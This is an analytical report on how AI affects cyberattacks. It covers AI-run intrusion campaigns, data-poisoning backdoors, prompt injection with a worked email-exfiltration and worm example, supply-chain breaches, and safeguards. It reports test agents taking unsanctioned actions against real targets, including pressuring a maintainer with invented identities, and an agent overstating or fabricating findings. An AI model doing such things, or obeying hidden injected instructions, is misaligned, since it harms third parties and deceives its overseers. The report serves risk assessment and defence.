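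### Tidy tasks and real attacks

Token limits and cheating cause errors in measuring a model's skill at the test tasks. Treating that skill as the ability to attack a real organisation adds a separate error. The tasks used to measure horizons are self-contained, with a clear goal and an automatic check for success. Like AISI's ranges, they have no security team to notice a failed attempt. Measured horizons therefore overstate how much of a real attack a model could carry out.

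GPT-5.3 Codex had a three-hour horizon in Lyptus's study, but it completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Irregular found that it did worse when a task needed prolonged coordination or time-sensitive decisions. Later models have closed much of that gap, so the ability to run long attacks may have recently grown faster than the horizon on short tasks. None of these series measures the ability to beat an alert security team, so it is unknown whether that ability is growing at a similar rate.

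However, AISI measured its time horizons using simple surrounding software, which tends to lower them. The published horizons may well be too low for a well-funded attacker on a poorly monitored network, but they are probably too high for an attack on a company that watches its network closely.

### Growth in coding and growth in hacking

AISI thinks that hacking ability is emerging from general gains in AI, according to gentic.news. This fits AISI's comparison with METR's results, which imply that the 80% horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's 4.7 months for hacking. Being able to read unfamiliar code, test an idea and recover from a mistake is useful for both.

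The similar doubling times are only modest evidence that hacking ability improves because general capability does, since the two groups use the same method on many of the same models. Developers could also be training their models on security tasks, which would raise hacking scores without any general gain. Anthropic's statement that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find vulnerabilities is more direct evidence.

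Special training seems to help a little. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary version of Astra, according to noze. If the two tests used similar conditions, most of the ability was already in the general model. A developer would then find it hard to improve a model's coding without also improving its hacking.

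## How have attackers used AI, and how much has it helped them?

Attackers have moved from asking AI for advice to letting it carry out much of an intrusion. By November 2026 they were using AI agents against American government agencies, South Korean financial companies and French websites. Most of these attacks relied on familiar methods, but AI made them faster and let attackers try more targets at once. How far the attackers' success depends on AI is much less certain. A randomised trial found little clear benefit, but its participants used models that were already outdated when the results came out.

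### Two campaigns run with Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal it labelled GTG-2002 had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations and extort money from them. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers and emergency services. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency from each, though these figures don't show how much any victim paid.

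Claude Code ran commands inside the victims' networks rather than only giving advice. But the criminal had got in through compromised remote-access connections and directed the agent throughout.

People did less of the work in a second case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

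People chose the targets. The group's software then split each attack into small tasks and handed them to several Claude agents. The agents mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them. Once inside, they collected passwords, worked out which systems each password opened, copied databases and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to spies. A person had to approve three steps: exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords to move further into the network, and taking data out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

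Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. If people had to do only the other 10–20%, the same team could run five to ten times as many intrusions in the same time. This is an upper limit, because the agents probably did some things that a skilled person would have skipped, and their mistakes created extra work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. Even if that means five, the group failed, as far as anyone knows, against five targets in six.

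Several security researchers doubted the report. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organisations could have used to look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler questioned how attackers could get such reliable work from models that often refuse everyone else's requests or give them poor results.

Beaumont's objection is a good one, because without indicators outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for what happened. The company inferred the AI's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests and didn't publish the calculation, so the 80–90% figure deserves little weight. Tentler's objection is weaker, because by Anthropic's own account the work was not very dependable. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. It sells Claude to defenders and urges security teams in the report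 to use AI, but it also had to admit that spies had used its product for an attack. The basic claim, that an agent did most of the hands-on work while people supervised, is easier to believe now that governments and other companies have reported similar attacks.

### Google's reports, from research aid to automatic exploits

Google's threat intelligence group has published regular reports on how attackers use AI. It watches for misuse of Google's Gemini models. It also learns from Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for victims, so it can see some attacks that used other companies' models.

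In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had begun to use malware that queries an AI model while it runs. Most uses were still more ordinary. In February 2026 Google described government-backed hackers who used Gemini to research targets, fix code and write convincing messages. An Iranian group, APT42, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would be likely to answer. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to research job roles and salaries at defence companies. One Chinese group used Gemini several days a week for coding and research, although the model refused its requests for prohibited tools.

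Google concluded at the time that no state group had achieved a breakthrough capability. These uses still matter because bad grammar and awkward phrasing used to give away many fraudulent emails, and a language model removes both. They are also hard to police because most requests look like ordinary office work.

In May Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computers, though an attacker still needed a valid username and password. It worked because the tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that trusted something it shouldn't have. Fuzzers, which test software by feeding it unexpected input, tend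 to miss such mistakes because they don't cause crashes.

Google had "high confidence" that a model, though probably not Gemini, had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script had long teaching-style comments, a textbook layout and a severity score that the model had invented. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google's other reason is that models are good at spotting this type of mistake, which makes its conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it. Google told the tool's maintainers and may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit, so the case shows what they could prepare but not that they caused any damage.

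The same report includes a less dramatic example that may be more typical. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google thought it would be impractical to build such a large collection of exploits without AI.

Google's next report, in September, described a criminal who built and launched a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, the criminal first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up AI agents there with written instructions to scan other organisations and collect their login details. The agents fixed errors and switched between internet addresses without waiting for a person, and they obtained thousands of credentials. The attack was harder to recognise because the traffic came from a legitimate company's cloud account.

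None of the techniques was new. Six hours is impressive, but Google has no figure for how long the same criminal would have needed without AI. Experienced criminals already have scanning tools, and setting up a familiar one may also take only a few hours. The agents' ability to handle errors unattended is probably a larger gain than speed, because conventional scripts tend to stop when they hit an error.

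In September Google had not yet seen attackers use AI to find and exploit zero-days without human help. Two months later it reported a system that did this for N-days, which are flaws that already have a patch. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes software called exploit_agent, which Google discovered on an attacker's exposed server. The software compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security update, works out which flaw the update repaired, then writes and runs an exploit, without needing a person's approval at any step.

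This is a real increase in autonomy, but the task is easier than finding a zero-day because the update shows where the flaw was. Google thinks attackers may prefer this approach for that reason. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the server also held victims' data and scripts for guessing passwords and removing other hackers' back doors, so some of the stolen data may have come from those older methods. A Russian-language comment in a settings file described exploit_agent as a "pilot", and the victims' data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google has not published a success rate for exploit_agent.

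In *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, Greig (2026) reports that Amazon said in November that Chinese hackers had apparently used an AI framework called Cairn to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia. If this is right, attackers are now using AI to find zero-days during real attacks, as models had already done in tests, although it's unclear how much a person guided the agent's search.

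### ARTEX and the attacks of late 2026

The espionage group in Anthropic's report had to build its own software for managing agents. A year later, attackers could download such software. One example is ARTEX, which a developer released in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one and states a goal in ordinary language. Agents then do the rest.

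Attackers had adopted ARTEX by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). In some intrusions they went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial companies exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but others had already copied and modified it. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

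The FBI's alert also covers an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, but reports of its scale differ. The alert dated 13 November refers to "access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning the separate accounts of individual customers. The version reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers instead to attempted sign-ins. Attempted sign-ins may fail, so this evidence does not show that 2,250 organisations were victims.

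ARTEX provides some evidence about defended networks, which AISI's Zero Energy test could not. In at least one intrusion, the attackers' agents tried several ways to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage a Windows network's accounts, but endpoint protection blocked them. The agents also generated a lot of detectable activity. Markovic quotes Google's view that such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. An attack that finishes in three hours may still succeed if nobody checks the alerts until the next morning.

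ARTEX attacks mostly didn't use the strongest models. On the attackers' systems that investigators examined, the most common models were the cheap DeepSeek Flash models from China. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of what criminals could do with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, but they suggest that attackers don't need a frontier model to break into poorly protected systems.

On 1 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed "numerous incidents" involving AI hacking frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA found that the frameworks had increased the speed of attacks, the number of targets and the variety of routes that attackers try, but had not changed attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit. Switzerland,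 Italy and Germany issued similar warnings, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) describes a shift to "largely automated" attacks. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and an executive order requires American agencies to use the term. The FBI did not name any victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), and CISA would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had breached.

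It is unclear how much AI contributed to the many breaches that American departments disclosed in the same weeks as these warnings. Firms that help victims told Reuters they were seeing 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI probably caused part of both increases, but nobody has separated its effect from other causes, such as better detection or a few unusually active criminal groups. Officials blamed most of the recent outages at federal agencies and technology companies on technical faults rather than attacks.

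### What these reports can't show

An AI company can read what its own users typed, but it often can't see what happened on the victim's network. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude. If an attacker runs ARTEX on a Chinese model, Anthropic and OpenAI will probably never know. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and striking cases get more attention than routine ones. The published cases therefore show that certain attacks happened, but not how common they are.

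Investigators who work for victims can see the damage but have to infer that AI was involved. The FBI suggests looking for very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. Some attackers also left the word "artex" in file names. A careful attacker would remove such traces, and a well-written conventional program can also act quickly. Counts of AI-assisted attacks could therefore be too high or too low, although counts based on obvious signs like file names probably miss more attacks than they wrongly include.

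Published accounts also mostly leave out failures, so nobody can use them to work out a success rate. Google complains about large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work, and for every published intrusion there may be many agents that moved around a network and achieved nothing.

### RAND's trial

Even a complete record of attacks wouldn't show how the same attackers would have done without AI, so finding out requires an experiment. AISI commissioned one from the research organisation RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, from novices to people with technical skills but below the level of expert hackers. Half of them had access to AI.

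The participants attempted three attack chains, with tasks in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest attack chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI, and the share of technical participants who finished was five points higher. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion rates for whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain them.

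That result is too weak to show that AI made no difference. Suppose the two skill groups were the same size, so that each comparison involved about 40 people with AI and 40 without. If around 40% of people finished, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 21 points, so the trial could miss a real 18-point benefit. A benefit that size would matter a lot if it applied to thousands of would-be criminals. The harder chains are even less useful for estimating the benefit, because so few people completed them that the groups can't be distinguished.

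Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their work at every stage. This fits the worry that AI will bring in new attackers, but it also suggests that many of them would have got stuck at later stages with the models of 2025.

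Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Because the comparison covers only people who finished, it could understate the gain in speed if AI helped some weaker participants finish, but slowly.

Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those, or about one in five AI users, needed at least three follow-up requests. The trial may understate how much AI helps a determined attacker, who has more time than a trial participant and can switch to a model that refuses less.

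The bigger problem with the trial is that its models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, came out before Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and ARTEX. A novice in the trial had to turn a model's help into a working attack, whereas a novice with ARTEX can state a goal and let the agents try. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. That is an investigator's judgement, not a measurement, but it is about current tools. Given both the trial and the FBI's judgement, I think, as most security officials do, that novices now gain more than the trial found, by an unknown amount.

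### Which steps AI makes cheaper

How much AI helps attackers also depends on which stage of an attack it helps with. To identify the stages that matter most, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had collected from 20 countries. From these they drew seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service, which floods a system with traffic until it stops working. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally required the most resources from attackers.

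Suppose a hypothetical intrusion takes 100 hours: 10 to research the victim, 60 to build an exploit and 30 to move through the network. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the attacker saves nine hours, and the intrusion still takes 91. If it makes building the exploit ten times faster, the total falls to 46 hours, and the attacker can carry out more than twice as many intrusions in the same time. Moving through the network then takes 30 of those 46 hours and becomes the bottleneck.

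Rodriguez and colleagues built a set of 50 tests focused on the stages of an attack that take the most effort. In 2025 they concluded that the models of the time were unlikely, by themselves, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That conclusion is out of date, but the method still helps in interpreting later cases. The Gemini users in Google's February report mostly saved time on research and writing, which often took little effort already. Software like exploit_agent removes skilled work that used to limit how many N-days a small group could exploit. In the 2025 espionage campaign, having to check Claude's output for false claims created a new bottleneck, which more reliable models should reduce.

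The method has two weaknesses. Google's collection contains only the attempts it noticed, so it probably underrepresents skilled groups that hide their use of AI. Different attackers also find different parts of an attack difficult. A government agency with a store of exploits may be short of people to read stolen documents, while a criminal gang may have enough people but few exploits.

### Attacks that no user asked for

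In July 2026, AI agents also attacked real systems during tests, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI reported an intrusion that month at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) concluded that security has to improve both where companies develop models and where outsiders test them.

At the end of the month AISI discovered a separate case. It had been running agents on simulated networks with internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, though most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent.

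In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which would have been a supply-chain attack. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to pressure one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it noted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

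OpenAI also reported that, during tests at Irregular, a model broke into a real website through a basic flaw, apparently because it mistook the site for part of the exercise. The model then found and used login details for the site.

These cases show that agents can combine hacking with deceiving real people over a long effort, which most cyber ranges don't test. They are weaker evidence that such attacks would succeed, since the attempt on the open-source project failed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how often agents would behave this way outside a test. Errors in some tasks led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, but it sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed.

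None of this was misuse, because the people who set the tasks wanted the agents to attack only simulated targets. The agents went beyond those targets to complete the tasks.

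## How does AI add new vulnerabilities to networked systems?

AI can weaken a network even when the attackers don't use it. Companies install insecure code that AI wrote, models recommend software packages that don't exist, attackers can tamper with a model's training data, and AI agents can follow instructions that attackers hide in documents. The first two problems start as accidents that an attacker may exploit later. Insecure code is probably the most common problem, but the most serious known break-ins through AI tools began with stolen credentials and tampered software, and didn't depend on fooling a model.

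### Code that works but isn't secure

A person who asks an AI agent for a program usually describes what the program should do but not what it should refuse to do. Suppose a company wants a feature that unpacks the archives its customers upload. The agent writes one, and it works when staff try it on a few normal archives. But a malicious archive can contain a file whose name points outside the intended folder. If the program doesn't check for this, it will write the file there, possibly overwriting something important. Tests that use only the kinds of archives customers ordinarily upload won't reveal the flaw.

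In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the code suggested by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, was vulnerable in situations where security mattered. Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) recounts this result and the partly conflicting results of later experiments on people who programmed with an assistant. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports Wessling's later finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests and that newer, larger models did no better.

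*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models by giving six coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task left out the faulty code, which could be one function, a whole file or a large part of the project, and the agent had to write a replacement from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack still succeeded against it.

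The agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but even the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 89% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 24.7%, so nearly three quarters of its working programs were vulnerable.

Wu and colleagues chose difficult tasks where the original developers had already made a mistake, so the original code would score zero on the same test. The results therefore don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure, but they do show that agents often repeat people's mistakes. Security experts who read 120 of the failed attempts found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw.

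The agents did best on memory errors, which a simple check can usually prevent, and 34% of those attempts were both working and secure. The rate was below 1% for flaws that reveal information the program should withhold. The code doesn't show which information is private, so an agent would have to think about who will use the program and who might attack it.

Reminding the agent about security can help. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its programs worked almost as often as before, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved. Different models also avoided different flaws. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six agents succeeded without a reminder, while all six failed on the other 56%. Having a second model review the first one's code would therefore probably catch more flaws, but many would remain.

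### Is AI code worse than human code?

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) provides the closest comparison of human and AI code. It compares nearly 800,000 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from descriptions of those functions. In Python and Java, automated scanners flagged more security problems in the AI versions, and more severe ones, even though the AI versions were only about half as long. In C, the scanners flagged fewer severe memory errors in the AI versions. However, most of the models tested were well behind today's.

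Studies of real projects also disagree about whether agents write less secure code than people. Kraishan examined changes that agents and people proposed to popular open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025, and found suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the people's. In *SWE-chat* (2026), by contrast, code written almost entirely by an agent introduced flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone.

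The way people use agents may explain much of the difference. In *SWE-chat*, code that people and agents wrote together had only about 1.2 times the human rate of flaws. Kraishan notes that the people in his study may have given their agents small, well-defined tasks. Those who let an agent write everything may also know less about security or work on riskier projects, so the 3.8 figure doesn't measure the models alone. Both studies searched for known patterns, which would miss most cases of a program revealing too much information.

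There is no good estimate of whether the newest models write safer code than people on the same tasks. The amount of code may matter more. By early 2026, AI was generating about half of the new code at Google, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). If a company replaced human-written code with AI code that had 20% fewer flaws per line, but produced twice as much code, it would end up with 60% more flaws.

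### Packages that don't exist

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). An AI model sometimes recommends a package with a plausible name that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who knows which names models tend to generate can publish malware under one of them and wait for programmers to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

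Spracklen and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that 5.2% of the software packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same requests to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates of nonexistent packages ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, and the one open-weight model did about as well as the others. The weaker models have caught up, but the lowest rate has barely changed since 2024, when the best model had already reached 3.6%.

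All five models invented the same 104 package names, about half of which differ from a real package's name by a single character. An attacker who managed to register one of these names could reach users of all five models.

Attackers have shown little interest so far. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names, or about 1%, within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Churilov had accidentally left his list of shared names online during that time. This made no detectable difference, though the comparison was so small that it could only have detected a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

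Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the wrong names that small models produced already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. It is safer to let programmers and agents install packages only from an approved list. This matters more with agents because they can install a package without anyone there to notice an odd name. Agents might invent fewer names if they look packages up first, but Churilov didn't test agents.

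### Poisoned training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants documents that teach a model to respond to a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with behaviour the attacker has chosen. A model with this kind of backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to expose it.

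*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed nearly constant across the model sizes tested. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. At every size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

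This backdoor made the models write gibberish after the trigger, which is easy to measure but of little use for breaking into a network. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour, such as getting an agent to run a malicious command, would take more documents. Their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

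A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous backdoor. They trained three small models, put them through post-training, and turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The trigger in this test was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur on that company's computers.

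But 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. With 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries at each. That test used a rare string of characters as the trigger, which had also worked much less well than the company name with 500,000 documents. Nobody has measured how well the company name would work with 2,500. So 250 documents are not known to be enough to take over an agent. However, the backdoors grew stronger with model size, which is a reason to worry about much larger models.

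A backdoored model could also write code with security flaws. For one type of flaw, a poisoned coding model in *Poison with Style* (2026) wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts that contained the backdoor's trigger and 5.8% of those that didn't. Anyone who found such a flaw would probably mistake it for an accident. An attacker who can't access a developer's training data could instead alter an open-weight model and offer the copy for download.

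Developers can try to filter poisoned documents out of the training data, but this is hard when the documents read like ordinary technical prose. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, because a backdoored agent still has to run the malicious command. These checks wouldn't catch subtle flaws in code the agent writes, which people would have to find through ordinary review and testing.

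### An email assistant with access to files

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and can't reliably distinguish between them. To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker therefore needs only a way to put text where an agent will read it.

An AI assistant may be able to read an employee's email, search the company's files and send messages. An attacker emails the employee what looks like an invoice. It contains a note, perhaps in white text on a white background, asking the assistant to find the latest customer list and send it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant opens the invoice. If it treats the note as an instruction, it finds the list and sends it.

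The attacker didn't need an exploit, a password or a mistake by the employee. The assistant had permission to open the list and to send email, so the company's security software may not raise an alarm. The theft is possible only because the assistant reads text from a stranger, can open private files and can send data out, and removing any one of these would prevent it. For example, the company could require the employee's approval before the assistant writes to a new address. This makes the assistant less useful, though, and an employee who has to approve fifty messages a day may stop reading them.

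Measured success rates for attacks on AI agents vary widely. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions hidden in emails worked 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model, while instructions in a group chat worked on every model. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), overall success ranged from 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% against GPT-5.2. Attempts to make an agent send an email to the wrong person succeeded up to 88.2% of the time.

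The rates were lower in a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), where 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, but the contest counted an attack as a success only if it also stayed concealed. Resistance depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

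Even a low success rate gives little protection to a company with many employees. If an email has a 0.5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it to 500 people has a 92% chance of at least one success. The attempts wouldn't be independent if everyone had the same assistant, because the email might then fail every time for the same reason or work on nearly everybody.

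The hidden note could also tell the assistant to copy the note into every email it sends. Other assistants that read those emails might do the same, and the prompt would spread like a worm without needing any unpatched software. If each affected assistant writes to n others, and a share q of them follow the note, then:

**new infections per infection = n × q**

The prompt spreads if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With 20 recipients, q has to be more than 5% for the prompt to spread. That is within the range *LivePI* found for email, so such a worm looks possible, at least among assistants that use the weaker models. But a worm also needs each assistant to reproduce the prompt accurately, which *LivePI* didn't measure, and any assistant that needs approval to send email could stop it.

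### Break-ins through AI tools

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for prompt injection. In October, the security company Forever Security described an instruction file, placed in a Downloads folder, that was designed to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarises the case.

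The biggest intrusions have used older methods. LiteLLM is a popular package that connects programs to models from many companies, so it often handles the access keys for all of them. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP hid credential-stealing software in LiteLLM and several other projects, including a vulnerability scanner. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP stole cloud keys and other login details, then made money from them by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. By August, terabytes of data from some very large organisations were online, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, which connects the leak to the LiteLLM breach.

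Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. Using a leaked master key that nobody had revoked, they stole tokens for GitHub, where developers store and publish code. They then released a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials and installed a backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

On 29 October attackers reached users of the AI code editor Cursor through a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. They started with a stolen access key for Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, and then obtained another credential from Cursor's internal data. They used that credential to put the extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 developers may have received it (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The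 extension collected information about the developer's computer and tried to open a hidden connection to the attackers (Arghire, 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*). The copies that Anthropic distributes were not affected.

These were ordinary supply-chain attacks, and a forgotten key or a tampered package could have done similar damage in any popular software. But AI tools are unusually attractive targets because they hold keys to many services and often have permission to run commands. Attackers exploited that permission in early 2026 with malicious add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. Its marketplace now scans every add-on automatically.

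The other remedies are mostly conventional too. Companies can revoke leaked keys promptly and give each tool only the access it needs. They can also wait before installing new releases. A one-day delay would have avoided the malicious Cursor extension, but waiting also postpones security fixes.

### One flaw in many networks

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 companies have a flaw in their login page. If separate programmers wrote the pages, an attacker may need a different exploit for each flaw. But the flaws may be identical if the same model wrote the pages, and one exploit could then work against all 50 companies.

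Using models from different developers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because different models can make the same mistakes. All five models, for example, invented the same 104 package names. In the test by Wu and colleagues, all six agents failed on 57 of the 150 vulnerabilities every time, whether they had to write one function or a large part of the project.

Shared packages such as LiteLLM can also spread one problem to many networks, but they are easier to repair than code written by a model. A package has maintainers and version numbers, so a company can check whether it has a faulty version and install the corrected one. Code that a model wrote separately for 50 companies has neither. Improving the model would stop it from repeating the mistake, but the 50 existing copies would still be vulnerable, and nobody would have a list of them.

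## Do the safeguards on leading models prevent misuse?

Safeguards on the leading models make misuse slower and riskier, but they don't reliably stop a skilled person who keeps trying. AISI's testers needed six hours to get around the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and they got around GPT-5.6's in every round of tests before its launch. GPT-6 Astra seems to resist such attempts much better, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The safeguards also hinder network defenders, because their requests often look just like an attacker's.

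### The layers a request passes through

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards that a request to Astra has to get through. The outermost layer controls access. Ordinary customers get a version with every restriction switched on, while people who prove their identity can apply for one that does more security work.

The next layer is the model's training. Developers show a model examples of requests it should refuse, such as a request for ransomware, and reward it for refusing similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this changes how the model behaves without removing the underlying ability. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the training, can therefore still give a user access to that ability. A universal jailbreak works on many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one.

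Separate programs called classifiers also check the conversation. A fast one flags text about cybersecurity or biology for a slower model, which reasons about the content and blocks answers that OpenAI's rules class as high-risk. For some uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. If these suggest harmful output is coming, the system holds back the text until another check has finished. This can work even when the user's wording looks innocent.

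In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the classifiers flagged 94.8% of risky biology examples but only 80.6% of risky cyber ones. The examples were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure how the classifiers perform on ordinary traffic.

In the last layers, OpenAI looks for patterns in an account's activity over time, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. It can then watch the account more closely, switch it to a stricter version of the model that refuses most ambiguous requests, or ban it.

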